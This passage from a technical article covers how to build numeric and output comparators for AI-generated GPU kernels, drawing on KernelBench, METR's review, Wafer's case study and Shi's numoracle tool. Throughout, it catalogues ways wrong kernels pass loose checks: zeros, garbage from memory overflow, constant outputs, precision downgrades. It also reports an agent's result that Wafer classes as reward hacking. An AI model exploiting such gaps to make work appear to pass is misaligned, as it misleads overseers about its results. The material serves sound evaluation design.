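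Some tolerances are that loose. A companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), compared hand-picked values of atol with the errors that correct kernels made in accumulated test runs. The gap was widest for attention, the operation with which a language model weighs the parts of a text against each other. In fp16, the chosen atol was 2,184 times larger than the correct kernel's errors justified, so an error a thousand times larger than normal rounding error would have passed. This is the most extreme case in one researcher's collection of tests, but Sarkar notes that people copy such thresholds from test to test and rarely revisit them.

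### Outputs that barely depend on the input

In its review of KernelBench, METR found problems whose correct answer is the same for every input. One problem averages the *n* outputs of a softmax, which sum to one, so the answer is always 1/*n*. A kernel that returns 1/*n* without reading its input is correct, but its speed is not evidence of the agent's ability to write kernels.

Other outputs are constant only on the test data. The average of a million standard normal numbers is usually within 0.002 of zero, so a kernel that always returns zero passes at 10⁻², but it would be wrong on any real data with a different average. METR also mentions loss functions, which reduce a large array to a single score and behave similarly. Tests for such problems need inputs that change the answer, so drawing more random inputs from the same distribution does not help.

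Functions with a limited range can hide errors in the steps before them. For example, tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 and is nearly flat for large inputs. It gives 0.995 for an input of 3 and almost exactly 1 for an input of 30. If a kernel computes 3 instead of 30 and then applies tanh, the final error is about 0.005, which passes a tolerance of 10⁻². Test inputs that keep the values passed to tanh near 0, where the function is steep, would reveal the fault.

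### Garbage that passes

Kernels can even pass without computing anything meaningful. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that the start-up's agent wrote for a KernelBench problem ending in a softmax over 16,384 values. The kernel seemed to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch.

The kernel stored each row in shared memory, a small, fast store on the processor. On this AMD chip, a group of threads can use 65,536 bytes of it. The row filled that space exactly, and two small arrays used to find the row's maximum and sum took the total 256 bytes over the limit. The AMD software at the time launched the kernel anyway. The kernel then read and wrote uninitialised memory when it used the two arrays, and it returned garbage after 0.02 milliseconds.

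Wafer's comparator accepted the result with both tolerances set to 10⁻³. A typical correct value was about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the garbage was small and nearly uniform. As with the other softmax kernels, the garbage passed because both the correct and the incorrect values were far smaller than the tolerance. Wafer also points out that softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1, but that range alone would not have been enough for the garbage to pass, since a garbage value of 0.3 is within it and would have failed.

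This is a company's account of its own system, but it includes part of the kernel's code, and the sizes in that code do exceed the limit by a total of 256 bytes. Wafer classes the case as reward hacking, meaning the agent gamed its score, but the overflow looks more like a mistake in counting memory.

Wafer noticed the problem because the speed was implausible. It then added a check that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. The contents of uninitialised memory change between runs, so this check rejects the faulty kernel. The check would not reject the softmax that works in blocks of 1,024 if that kernel makes the same mistake every time. It would, however, reject correct kernels whose threads add numbers in an order that varies between runs.

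### When an approximation is legitimate

No reasonable softmax task would accept zeros, garbage or rows that sum to 384. Lower precision is harder to judge. KernelBench's developers chose their original tolerance partly to allow changes of precision, so a model that switched to fp16 was arguably doing what they meant to allow. Lin and colleagues list the same behaviour as an exploit, but they recognise that some problems do not need all 32 bits and permit lower precision if the input and output formats match and the result meets tight tolerances.

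Someone writing a task can settle most such disputes in advance by stating:

- the number formats for the inputs, the outputs and the running totals inside the calculation. A kernel that multiplies in 16 bits and adds in 32 is often accurate enough when one that also adds in 16 is not
- the range of inputs the program must handle, including unusual ones such as a row of equal numbers
- how much error the user can tolerate, and whether that applies to each value or to the output as a whole
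- any exact property that must survive, such as rows that sum to one

Leaving out the small constant in layer normalisation is a fault unless the task rules out rows of equal numbers. Returning a constant is acceptable only if the formula gives that constant for every permitted input, not just for the test data.

*KernelBenchX* (2026), a later benchmark, handles one kind of approximation openly. Its quantisation tasks ask for numbers stored in very few bits, so large rounding errors are part of the job. A separate check reads the source code to confirm that the kernel really performs the conversion. The output must then meet three limits at once, which vary by task:

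- cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to 0.95
- relative error of at most 0.05 to 0.10
- root-mean-square error of at most 0.10 to 0.15

A bad result could pass any one of these measures. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of two arrays and ignores their overall scale, so an array with every value doubled gets a perfect score. The softmax computed in blocks of 1,024 would score above 0.999. Root-mean-square error is absolute, so both that kernel and a block of zeros would pass it on the softmax problem. Both would fail on relative error, which compares the size of the errors with the size of the correct output.

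### Checks that scale with the output

Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar replacement for KernelBench's check. Their main measure is the relative error over the whole output:

√(sum of squared errors) / √(sum of squared reference values) < 0.02

They also require the largest single error to be less than 5% of the largest reference value. Multiplying both outputs by a thousand changes neither measure, so small outputs get no extra allowance. A block of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1 unless the correct output is also all zeros.

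The next check counts the nonzero values to measure what share of the output the kernel wrote. It compares this share with the reference's, because some correct outputs are mostly zeros. One correct kernel in the study multiplied triangular matrices, so only 50.01% of its output was nonzero.

Finally, they test an invariant, a property that every correct output must have. Softmax rows must sum to one, and normalised rows must have length one.

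The table below applies these checks to four wrong kernels for the softmax problem. The last is an invented kernel that ignores its input and writes the average value everywhere. The relative errors are for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, an assumption that fits the largest output Agarwal and colleagues report.

| Kernel | Tolerance 10⁻² | Tolerance 10⁻⁴ | Relative error (limit 0.02) | Share written | Row sum |
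|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | passes | passes | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Softmax in blocks of 1,024 | passes | fails | about 383 | 100% | 384 |
| 1,024 correct values per row, zeros elsewhere | passes | passes | about 0.999 | 0.3% | 0.0026 |
| 1/393,216 everywhere | passes | passes | about 0.27 | 100% | 1 |

Only the relative error rejects all four kernels. The share of the output written cannot detect the blockwise softmax, because its rows could sum to 384 only if it had filled all 384 blocks. This contradicts the claim by Agarwal and colleagues that any one of their checks detects both of the kernels they found. They also write that a kernel cannot satisfy an invariant by accident. The invented kernel does satisfy the invariant, though an agent would have to know the row length to write that kernel.

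A candidate can also appear to have written more of its output than it did. METR removed one implausibly fast result in which the candidate had probably received the memory that the reference had just used. That memory still held the correct answer, so an output the candidate never wrote to would have looked complete. Running the candidate first, or filling its output with an invalid value beforehand, prevents this.

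The relative error depends mostly on the largest values, so a kernel can get the small ones badly wrong and still pass. Suppose a correct output contains one value of 1,000 and 99 values of 1. A kernel that returns 1,000 and 99 copies of 2 has a relative error of about 0.01 and passes, although 99 of its 100 values are twice the correct value. It also passes the check on the largest error, which is only 0.1% of the largest value. KernelBench's ordinary inequality rejects the kernel because it allows a difference of only 0.02 where the correct value is 1. The two kinds of check miss different faults, and running both takes little compute.

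Dividing each error by its own reference value rejects correct kernels. When Agarwal and colleagues tried this, with a minimum divisor of 10⁻¹² to avoid dividing by zero, three correct convolutions appeared wrong by a factor of 10¹¹ because some of their correct outputs were almost zero.

The limit also has to suit the number format. Agarwal and colleagues worked in bfloat16, where rounding changes a value by up to about 0.4%, so a limit of 2% leaves room for errors to build up. On an fp32 task, the same limit would accept ordinary calculations done in fp16 or bfloat16. A loose relative limit detects missing work but not a precision downgrade. Detecting a downgrade requires a limit derived from the errors of correct fp32 programs.

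### Changing the tests

With better inputs, an ordinary tolerance can again catch wrong kernels. *KernelBenchX* tests each kernel on normally distributed inputs and then on inputs in which about one number in a thousand is multiplied by 50. In a softmax row of 393,216 numbers, that would produce nearly 400 very large positive or negative inputs. The largest would usually account for most of the row's total, so its correct output would be close to 1. A kernel that returned zeros would be off by nearly 1 there and would fail even a tolerance of 10⁻². *KernelBench v0.1* offers several other input distributions, but its problems still use the standard normal distribution by default.

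If better inputs are not enough, the designer can remove the problem. METR removed KernelBench problems whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, those whose outputs hardly varied between random inputs, and those whose outputs were too uniform along one dimension of the array. It repaired some others by changing the model weights or the spread of the inputs. In all, it removed 45 of the 250 problems, although the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab puts the number at 43.

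Such problems can distort a benchmark's headline result. Turing reports that Sakana AI, a research company, measured an average speedup of 3.13x on its revised benchmark, robust-kbench, before removing contaminated tasks and 1.49x afterwards. A kernel that skips its work can be hundreds of times faster than one that does it, so a few such kernels can raise the average considerably.

The Stanford developers fixed the problems they could and replaced the rest. They kept some unusual operations that METR had flagged but that real programs use. One sequence they repaired had applied softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. They wanted outputs to vary with the input and stay within the range the tolerances were set for. The four problems that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2026 suggest that some outputs still fall outside that range.

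Removing a task from the benchmark has a drawback too. A benchmark can omit a softmax over very long rows, but a team that uses one in its product still has to test it. That team needs either inputs that produce some large outputs or a tolerance that scales with the small ones.

A quick way to find weak problems is to divide the largest reference output by atol. If the result is about 1 or less, an all-zero output passes. Agarwal and colleagues included such a problem in the first draft of DLRM-Bench, their set of 12 kernel problems from recommendation systems. Its largest output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the tolerance. After they changed the starting values, the lowest ratio in the set was 38.9. Zeros now fail on all 12 problems, but on the one with the lowest ratio, a kernel could still pass the original check while returning zero for every value smaller than about 2.6% of the largest.

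## Setting a numeric tolerance that correct programs can meet

A usable tolerance has to exceed the errors that correct programs make on the test inputs, so the designer must first estimate those errors. The errors depend on which number formats the program may use, and the measured difference between the program's output and the reference values also depends on which program supplies those values.

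### Stating the precision the task requires

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, tested five matrix multiplications written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. All five failed KernelBench's fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and passed at 10⁻³. They failed at the tighter tolerance because, on recent NVIDIA chips, Triton by default multiplies fp32 matrices in TF32, which keeps only 10 of fp32's 23 fraction bits. All five passed at 10⁻⁴ when the researchers requested full precision, which is considerably slower.

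An agent that deliberately downgraded to TF32 for speed would produce the same kernel. Martínez and Sorensen call the two versions equally defensible, which is fair if the task specifies no precision. In that case, the tolerance determines whether the kernel passes, and a slightly different tolerance would reverse the result.

Shi calls the missing statement a precision plan. It specifies the formats of the output, the running totals, and every stored intermediate result, as well as any conversion to very few bits and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential. It leaves open the order of the additions and how the kernel divides its work into blocks.

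Some choices that seem to concern only order also belong in the plan. A kernel may split a long sum among several groups of threads and store each group's partial total. If it stores these totals in bfloat16, it rounds more often than a kernel that keeps them in fp32, so the plan must specify whether this is allowed. Two correct kernels for the same operation can also follow different plans. For example, Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of kernels for training language models, lets users choose whether RMS normalisation applies its weights in bfloat16 or fp32.

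### Choosing the reference

Most kernel tests compare the candidate with a PyTorch program running in the same number format. That program also rounds, possibly more often than the candidate, so the tolerance has to cover the errors of both programs.

Shi gives an example from Liger's RMS normalisation. The kernel computes a gradient, a number that tells the training process how to adjust the model. For one element, the results were:

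- calculation in 64-bit numbers (float64): about 0.00146491
- Liger's bfloat16 kernel: 0.00146484
- PyTorch's bfloat16 reference: 0.0018158

The kernel is within 0.005% of the float64 value, and the reference is 24% off. PyTorch's default test for bfloat16 allows a difference of about 0.00004 here, but the kernel and the reference differ by 0.00035, so the test rejects the kernel because of the reference's error. In Shi's experiments, the PyTorch defaults rejected 24% of correct Liger runs, including every bfloat16 and fp16 run of RMS normalisation.

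Du and colleagues found two benchmark problems where the official reference differs from a float64 version of itself by more than the benchmark's tolerance, so a candidate that returned the exact answer would fail.

A float64 reference is usually fairer, because its rounding errors are negligible beside those of a 16-bit or 32-bit kernel. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* also grades against a full-precision computation. The reference should receive the same inputs as the candidate, already rounded to the candidate's input format. Otherwise the comparator counts input rounding as the candidate's error.

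However, changing the reference does not fix a badly chosen tolerance. Shi tuned tolerances for Liger on ordinary random inputs of a single size, as a developer might before a release. On the wider set of test inputs, those tolerances rejected 19.9% of correct runs against the PyTorch reference and 18.0% against the float64 one. The remaining false rejections came from differences between the inputs.

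### How much error a correct sum makes

Sums cause much of the rounding error in GPU kernels, since every output of a matrix multiplication or a normalisation involves a sum. The size of this error can be worked out from the unit roundoff *u*, the largest relative error a single rounding can make, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in fp32 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.4%) in bfloat16.

Suppose a program adds *n* products, x₁y₁ to xₙyₙ. The machine rounds each product once, then rounds again after each addition that the product passes through, of which there are at most *n* − 1. Each rounding multiplies the result by a factor between 1 − *u* and 1 + *u*. After *n* such factors, a product has changed by a proportion of at most

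γₙ = nu / (1 − nu)

as long as *nu* is below 1. Adding up these changes gives the worst case for the whole sum:

|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

This bound covers the case in which every rounding pushes the result in the same direction. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) models rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. These errors partly cancel, so their total grows with √n·u rather than n·u. In this model, the error stays below about λ√n·u times the same sum of absolute terms, except with a probability of at most about 2n·exp(−λ²/2). The tester chooses λ to make that probability as small as needed.

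Ipsen and Zhou (2019) derived similar bounds in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, including one that does not assume independence. They also report the standard objection that rounding errors do not behave like random variables. A program makes the same rounding errors every time it runs on a given input, so the probability describes the model of the errors, not variation between runs. The √n estimate is still much closer to observed errors than the worst-case bound is. For data that average close to zero, it can even be too large, as Higham and Mary later proved in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*.

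For a sum of 4,096 products, the two estimates depend heavily on the format of the running total. The last two columns are proportions of the sum of absolute terms:

| Format of the running total | n·u | Worst case, γₙ | Typical growth, √n·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.0000038 |
| fp16 | 2 | no bound | 0.031 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | no bound | 0.25 |

In fp32 the worst case is 64 times the typical figure. Setting λ to 6 gives a limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of the worst case, and under the model a correct sum exceeds it at most once in about 8,000 outputs. A kernel with a million outputs needs a larger margin. Setting λ to 9 gives a limit that is still a seventh of the worst case, and the chance that any of the million outputs exceeds it is about 1 in 50 million.

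The other two rows show why the plan must specify the format of the running total. A kernel that reads and writes bfloat16 but adds in fp32 produces sums accurate to a few parts in a million before the final rounding, while one that also adds in bfloat16 can be off by a quarter.

Even in fp32, a correct kernel can fail a strict test if the sum is long enough. Martínez and Sorensen tested a textbook matrix multiplication, which adds its products from left to right, on a KernelBench problem where each output is the sum of about a million (2²⁰) products. It failed with a maximum difference of 53.5. When they switched to Kahan summation, which uses a second number to carry the digits lost in each addition, the maximum difference fell to about 0.03 and the kernel passed.

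If the outputs were of order one, as they say, a difference of 0.03 would also have failed, because the tolerance near 1 is only 0.0002. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the benchmark's softmax problem, the products average a quarter and each output is about 262,000. Neighbouring fp32 numbers of that size are 0.031 apart, which matches the difference that remained. On this reading, the first kernel's error of 53.5 was about 0.02% of the output, and the tolerance allowed 0.01%, or about 26. The typical-growth estimate for rounding error is 16 and the worst case is about 17,000, so 53.5 is an unremarkable maximum over many outputs, and a task that leaves the order of additions open has to accept it.

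### When large terms cancel

Both bounds are proportional to the sum of the absolute terms, which can be far larger than the result. Suppose each of the 4,096 terms has a magnitude of about 1. If all are positive, the total is about 4,096 and the typical error in fp32 is about 0.016, or four parts in a million. If half are negative and the total is 1, the estimated error is still 0.016, or 1.6% of the result. If the total is 0.01, the error can exceed the result.

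The actual error depends on the order in which the terms are added. When positive and negative terms alternate, the running total stays small and so do its rounding errors. A kernel that adds all the positive terms first is equally correct, but its running total climbs to about 2,048 before it falls, so its rounding errors can be larger.

No relative tolerance suits both the first case and the last, because the relative error of a correct kernel has no upper limit when terms cancel. The allowance should grow with the sum of absolute terms instead. For a matrix multiplication, the tester can compute this sum, *S*, by multiplying the absolute values of the two input matrices in float64. A suitable test for each output is then approximately

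|candidate − reference| ≤ λ√n · u_acc · S + u_out · |reference|

where u_acc is the unit roundoff of the running total and u_out that of the output. The second part allows for the final rounding when the kernel stores its result.

A cheaper version uses only the reference output. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark of 722 kernels for agents that optimise code, raise atol to at least

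ε · √n · (largest reference value in the output)

where ε is the spacing of the running total's format just above 1, about twice *u*. Integer and true-or-false outputs must match exactly. Small errors can pass in every element and still add up, so the comparator also limits the relative error of the output as a whole, which a block of zeros would fail.

This version works if at least one output is about as large as the sums of absolute terms. If cancellation makes every output small, the allowance shrinks too, and the comparator rejects correct kernels. Budanaz and colleagues report that on some inputs from older test suites, cancellation made it impossible to accept legitimate reorderings while rejecting wrong outputs. They argue that inputs and tolerance have to be designed together, and they repaired the inputs of 201 of the 494 kernels they adapted. Du and colleagues measured how harsh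 test inputs can be before a fixed tolerance starts to reject correct kernels.

### Calibrating on correct runs

A tester can also measure the errors of correct kernels and set the tolerance slightly above them, without analysing the arithmetic. For each operation and number format, Sarkar runs a correct kernel on many inputs, records the largest absolute error in each run against a float64 reference, and sets the new atol to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors.

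Sarkar applied the calibrated values to seven faulty kernels of the kind that language models write, each paired with a correct one. Detection of faulty runs rose from 73.2% to 82.4% (1,805 to 2,034 of 2,467), and false rejections rose from 0 to 20 of 1,882. Most of the gain came from kernels that mishandle the end of a row at some array sizes. For one such softmax kernel in fp16, detection rose from 28% to 66%. Detection stayed at 96% for a faulty GELU kernel because its errors were already large enough for the old tolerance to catch.

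False rejections would probably be more common on new inputs than Sarkar's 20 suggest, since Sarkar set the tolerances and counted the rejections on the same runs. Shi applied the same rule to three libraries, calibrating on one set of inputs and testing on another. On the test inputs, the tolerances rejected 32% of correct runs for Liger, 31% for Unsloth (another library for training language models), and 41% for vLLM. On rows of nearly equal or nearly zero numbers, they rejected 90% to 100% of correct runs.

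Shi's test is hard on the method because it calibrated on 10 random seeds of ordinary inputs in one size, whereas Sarkar's collection includes awkward sizes and three kinds of input values. The percentages above also come from comparisons with low-precision PyTorch rather than the float64 that Sarkar specifies. However, the variants Shi tried, including one with a float64 reference, still had false rejection rates of 23% to 54%. When Shi calibrated on the evaluation inputs, the rate fell to between 2.2% and 4.6%, so the percentile rule is reasonable for inputs like those used to calibrate it but doesn't protect against false rejections on others.

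Calibrating on a wider range of inputs can make the tolerance too loose for ordinary ones. In bfloat16, correct versions of the gradient kernel for RMS normalisation need both tolerances at 0.00625 to pass on ordinary random inputs. On rows whose mean square is almost zero, they need 0.125, because the kernel divides by its square root, which magnifies earlier rounding errors. A single setting that covers both kinds of input is 20 times too loose for the ordinary ones.

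Errors also build up when a kernel combines several operations. *MKEvolve* reports that, for attention in bfloat16, setting a fixed threshold on the final output means trading off rejected correct results against missed bugs. It therefore splits the kernel into its operations and checks each intermediate result. The tolerance for each is the largest error in 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations. This works only if the agent's kernel exposes its intermediate results, and fast kernels often avoid storing them.

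### Deriving a tolerance from number formats

Hand-picked tolerances can be extremely large. Liger's bfloat16 test for one type of neural-network layer sets atol to 10,000. AMD's kernel library aiter used an atol of 100 in its tests of mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks. Shi quotes a proposal to replace that number with values derived from the formats:

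rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K · u_acc)

atol = f · P · max(u_c, 2u_o, K · u_acc)

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the calculation, the output and the running total. *K* is the number of terms in each sum, *f* is a safety factor, and *P* is the largest power of two that does not exceed the largest reference value.

For a bfloat16 multiplication with 4,096 terms per sum, an fp32 running total, a largest output of 100 and *f* at 1, output rounding dominates the error, so rtol is 0.0039. *P* is 64, which makes atol 0.5. This is 200 times stricter than an atol of 100, and the tester needs no trial runs to find it. But a program could still return zero for every output smaller than about 0.5 and pass, because atol scales with the largest value in the array. The formula also ignores cancellation, and its K · u_acc term assumes the worst case, so the tolerance becomes increasingly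 loose for very long sums.

AMD's *check_err.hpp Source File*, from another of the company's kernel libraries, contains functions that compute similar thresholds. It also tests separately for NaN ("not a number") and infinite values, which can make a tolerance check accept wrong outputs. A calculation such as zero divided by zero produces NaN, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN counts as false, so a comparator that rejects an output only when "error > tolerance" will accept NaN. If the reference value is infinite, a relative tolerance becomes infinite too, and any finite answer passes. AMD's comparator rejects all NaN and infinite values by default, with an option to accept infinities that match.

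With *f* at 1, the aiter formula rejected 3.3% of correct Liger runs, 8.7% of correct Unsloth runs and 97% of correct vLLM runs in Shi's tests. Much of the vLLM figure may be due to the low-precision reference, because every fixed tolerance Shi tried rejected at least 31% of the correct vLLM runs. The vLLM kernels also chain several operations, while the formula describes a single sum. A larger *f* would reject fewer correct kernels and miss more faults.

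### Computing a limit for each input

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate limit for each number in the output, using that test's inputs. The tester writes the reference as a short program and marks each step with the format the precision plan prescribes. The tool runs this program in float64 and keeps an error estimate beside each value. Where the plan calls for rounding, the tool adds the largest error the rounding could introduce. Where the program multiplies a value by 50, the tool also multiplies its error estimate by 50. If a normalisation divides one row by a tiny number, the limit rises for that row and stays tight for the others.

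The difficult part is deciding which errors can cancel. In one of Shi's examples, a program multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3/512 and adds the results. In bfloat16 the multiplier rounds to 1 + 4/512, so every term has the same error of 1/512 and the total is wrong by exactly 8. An analysis that treated the 4,096 errors as independent would set a limit of 1.42 and reject every correct kernel. The tool records that all these errors come from one rounding, so it adds them in full and sets the limit at 17.1.

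At the end, the limit for each output is

B = D + min(W, λR)

*D* collects the errors that the tool does not assume will average out, such as those from library functions. *W* is the worst-case total of the remaining errors, and *R* measures their typical size. The tool chooses λ so that, under its assumptions, a correct kernel has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing per call.

A second check uses the fact that a 16-bit output can take only certain values. Near 1.9, two neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1.8984 and 1.9063. If the true value is 1.9043, a correct kernel stores 1.9063, while a faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding stores 1.8984. The faulty kernel's error of 0.0059 is within the ordinary rounding allowance of 0.0074, but the second check rejects the output because correct rounding could not have produced 1.8984.

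Shi tested the tool on 13 operations from Liger, Unsloth and vLLM. The false-rejection test included correct kernels and harmless variants of them, for example with different block sizes or reordered sums. Across 33,960 such runs on each of two graphics processors, numoracle rejected none. Shi then made 124 mutants, copies of the correct kernels with one deliberate fault each, such as an extra rounding or an off-by-one error at the end of a row. The table pools the results for the three libraries on the unmodified correct kernels and the mutants:

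| Comparator | Mutants caught, of 124 | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0 of 3,600 |
| aiter formula, f = 1 | 83 | 646 of 3,600 (17.9%) |
| Each library's own tolerances | 77 | 183 of 2,240 (8.2%) |
| atol = rtol = 10⁻² | 76 | 208 of 3,600 (5.8%) |
| PyTorch defaults | 59 | 1,210 of 3,600 (33.6%) |

A mutant counts as caught only if the comparator accepts the correct kernel on the same input. The PyTorch defaults are strict, but they come last because they rejected every correct vLLM run, so no vLLM mutant could count as caught.

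The tool also detected six of seven past bugs in Liger and Unsloth without rejecting the corrected versions. In vLLM's Mamba2 kernels, it detected the memory-offset fault in all 120 runs and the second fault, which vLLM's stricter test had missed, in 83 of 90 runs.

### Whether a tuned tolerance does as well

Part of numoracle's advantage in the table comes from the reference, because numoracle uses float64 while the fixed tolerances use PyTorch in low precision. Shi therefore also tested 400 tuned configurations, which varied the reference (PyTorch or float64), whether tolerances were set per operation or per output, and the safety factor (from 1 to 16).

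The best configuration that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of Liger inputs caught 31 of the 53 Liger mutants, while numoracle caught 50. When the limit was 10%, the best configuration caught 42. Configurations that caught 50 rejected at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs and at least 35% on the rows with almost no variation or size. For Unsloth, the best configuration caught 22 of 27 mutants and numoracle caught 25. For vLLM, they caught 36 and 41 of 44. Both gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

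The Liger result depends on those unusual rows, because the 1% limit applied to them too. On the main inputs alone, a much simpler method did almost as well. For each operation and format, Shi set atol and rtol to the same value, the smallest that passed every correct run. These tolerances caught 47 mutants with the PyTorch reference and 44 with float64, with no false rejections on the runs used to set them. But they rejected about half of the correct runs on the unusual rows.

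A benchmark that draws its inputs from the same distribution each time can therefore use tolerances calibrated on that distribution and catch most of these faults. A team that must accept kernels for data it has not seen has more reason to compute limits for each input. When Shi used inputs with a wide range of sizes or added a large common offset to every row, the best tuned tolerances rejected about 30% of correct runs, while numoracle rejected none.

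However, the tool returned no verdict on 634 of the 17,016 calls with shifted inputs (3.7%). All were fp16 operations whose results were so close to the largest number the format can hold that the tool could not rule out an overflow. The kernels were correct, so treating these results as failures would reject correct programs, but treating them as passes would give an agent a reason to seek out such inputs. Rerunning the test with smaller inputs is safer than either.

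The guarantee of one false rejection in a million assumes that rounding errors average zero whatever the errors before them, which is plausible for random inputs but false for an array of identical values. The guarantee also assumes that library functions and the chip's matrix hardware are as accurate as specified in the tool's profile. A calibration run of under a minute tests this accuracy for each chip and compiler, but cannot prove it. Calibration also showed that the matrix hardware on both processors was biased towards zero, so the tool counts those errors in full. There were no false rejections in 33,960 runs, but that is too few runs to confirm a rate of one in a million.

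A stricter mode drops the assumption about averages and uses worst-case limits throughout. It caught as many mutants as the normal mode, but in fewer of the runs. Its limits were 2.2 to 4.4 times wider for longer calculations, and on one past bug it missed all 20 fp16 cases of a kind that the normal mode had detected.

Of the eight mutants that numoracle missed, three had the small constant of a normalisation in the wrong place, which on ordinary rows changes a 16-bit output by less than its final rounding. In fp32 the change was visible but fell within the tool's generous allowance for library functions. On rows with a mean square close to the constant, the tool detected the fault every time. Another mutant was closer to the exact answer than the original kernel, so there was no loss of accuracy to detect. Three changes to vLLM kernels left the largest error unchanged.

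Shi states that any comparator that accepts every correct output must also accept a faulty program's output when a correct program could have produced it from the same input. A tighter tolerance cannot help in that case, so the tester needs a different input or another output to compare. For example, two faults in a loss function appeared once the test compared the loss for each row instead of the average over all rows.

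Running numoracle's checks took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel, but that is only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster processor, plus about 11 to build the reference. Writing the references takes more work. Most take fewer than 30 lines, but the one for Mamba2 takes 145 with its helper functions. The precision plan also has to be right. One of Shi's draft plans listed a bfloat16 product as fp32, and the tool rejected a correct kernel until an audit found the mistake.

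### Accuracy or agreement with a particular program

All of this assumes that the user wants results close to the exact mathematical answer. Sometimes the user wants to reproduce a particular program's results, including its rounding. For example, someone who replaces one kernel in a trained model may want the model to behave exactly as before, even if the old kernel was less accurate. Shi calls the first goal accuracy and the second parity.

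Accuracy and parity with another implementation can conflict, as in a change to Liger's kernel for GEGLU, a function used in language models. Hugging Face's widely used software for running these models rounds an intermediate result to a lower precision. Liger's kernel did not, which made it more accurate, but its developers added the rounding to match. Both versions pass when measured for accuracy, so by that standard nothing needed fixing. A tolerance tuned against the PyTorch reference rejected the old version and accepted the new one in 74 of 80 runs. Those rejections were correct if the goal is parity, but false if the goal is accuracy, because the old kernel was more accurate.

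For parity, the reference has to reproduce the trusted program's deliberate roundings, so a plain float64 calculation is the wrong choice. Even then, if two programs reach almost the same value but on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, one rounds up and the other rounds down, leaving them a full step apart. numoracle's limits have to allow for this, and in parity mode they were too wide to distinguish the two GEGLU kernels.

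Parity in this sense still doesn't fix the order of additions. A user who needs identical bits must fix that order too, which removes much of an agent's freedom to make a kernel faster. Task writers should specify whether they require accuracy, parity or identical bits, because the PyTorch value that was 24% off in the Liger example is a bad reference for accuracy but possibly the right one for parity.

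### What a formal proof adds

Martínez and Sorensen argue that no tolerance test is adequate for kernels written by AI, and that each kernel should come with a computer-checked proof. They used Kuiper, a framework in which the programmer writes the kernel together with a mathematical statement of what it computes. A verifier checks that the kernel matches the statement for every permitted input, and Kuiper then translates the kernel into ordinary GPU code. Coding agents, with a human reviewer, wrote verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation problems.

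Such a proof excludes faults that tests often miss. The kernel cannot read outside its arrays, its threads cannot interfere with each other's data, and it cannot work at one array size and fail at another that the statement covers. It also cannot contain code that misbehaves only on a particular input, which random testing would almost certainly never trigger.

The proofs give less assurance about rounding. Martínez and Sorensen count 14 kernels whose results provably equal the specified floating-point answer, although their list of all 100 problems marks 22 as exact. For the rest, including every matrix multiplication and softmax, the proof shows that the kernel performs the right algebra but does not bound the rounding error. The left-to-right multiplication, which differed by 53.5, and the Kahan version, which passed, satisfy the same specification. A verified kernel can therefore fail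 a tolerance test even though its logic is correct. Such a proof would probably also not rule out a kernel that calculated in needlessly low precision.

A proof of the algebra doesn't cover rounding, so a team that has one still needs a numeric tolerance. But the tolerance then only has to separate acceptable rounding from excessive rounding, and no longer has to detect missing rows or misplaced values. A loose atol does the most damage when it is used to detect those faults.

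Even with a proof, someone must check that the mathematical statement describes the intended operation, and the verifier, the translation into GPU code and the compiler could all contain bugs. Small pieces of unverified code connect each kernel to the benchmark, and the researchers left a few technical proof steps about memory access unfinished. The verified kernels are also not yet competitive in speed with hand-tuned code, so a team that wants the fastest kernel will usually have to rely on testing.

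## Normalising outputs without discarding errors

Numeric tolerances apply to only part of most outputs. Programs also print names, dates, tables and error messages, and two correct programs may write these differently. Most comparators therefore normalise both outputs first. A normaliser is a function *N* that rewrites an output into a common form, and the comparator accepts the candidate if

N(candidate output) = N(reference output)

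Equality after normalisation by *N* is a true equivalence, unlike closeness within a tolerance, so a chain of accepted rewrites cannot drift away from the original as long as *N* stays the same. However, the comparator cannot detect differences that *N* removes. If *N* deletes all spaces, "1 23" and "12 3" both become "123", so a program that splits a line in the wrong place passes.

Rounding is a poor normaliser for measured numbers, which still need to be compared within a tolerance. Rounded to two decimal places, 12.3449 becomes 12.34 and 12.3451 becomes 12.35, so two values 0.0002 apart fail to match. Yet 12.3451 and 12.3549, which are 49 times as far apart, both become 12.35 and match.

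### What each step removes

The table lists common normalisation steps, with an invented case where each is harmless and one where it removes part of the task.

| Step | Harmless | Removes part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unify line endings | The same report written on Windows and Linux | A file for a device that accepts only one kind |
| Strip whitespace | Spaces at the end of a sentence | The indentation of Python code, which determines what runs |
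| Ignore letter case | Headings in a report | Passwords, or file names on Linux |
| Reformat numbers | A length printed as 3 or 3.0 | Version 1.10 turned into version 1.1 |
| Sort lines | Regions that may come in any order | A ranking, or the steps of a recipe |
| Remove duplicates | Countries where a firm has customers | Payments, two of which happen to be equal |
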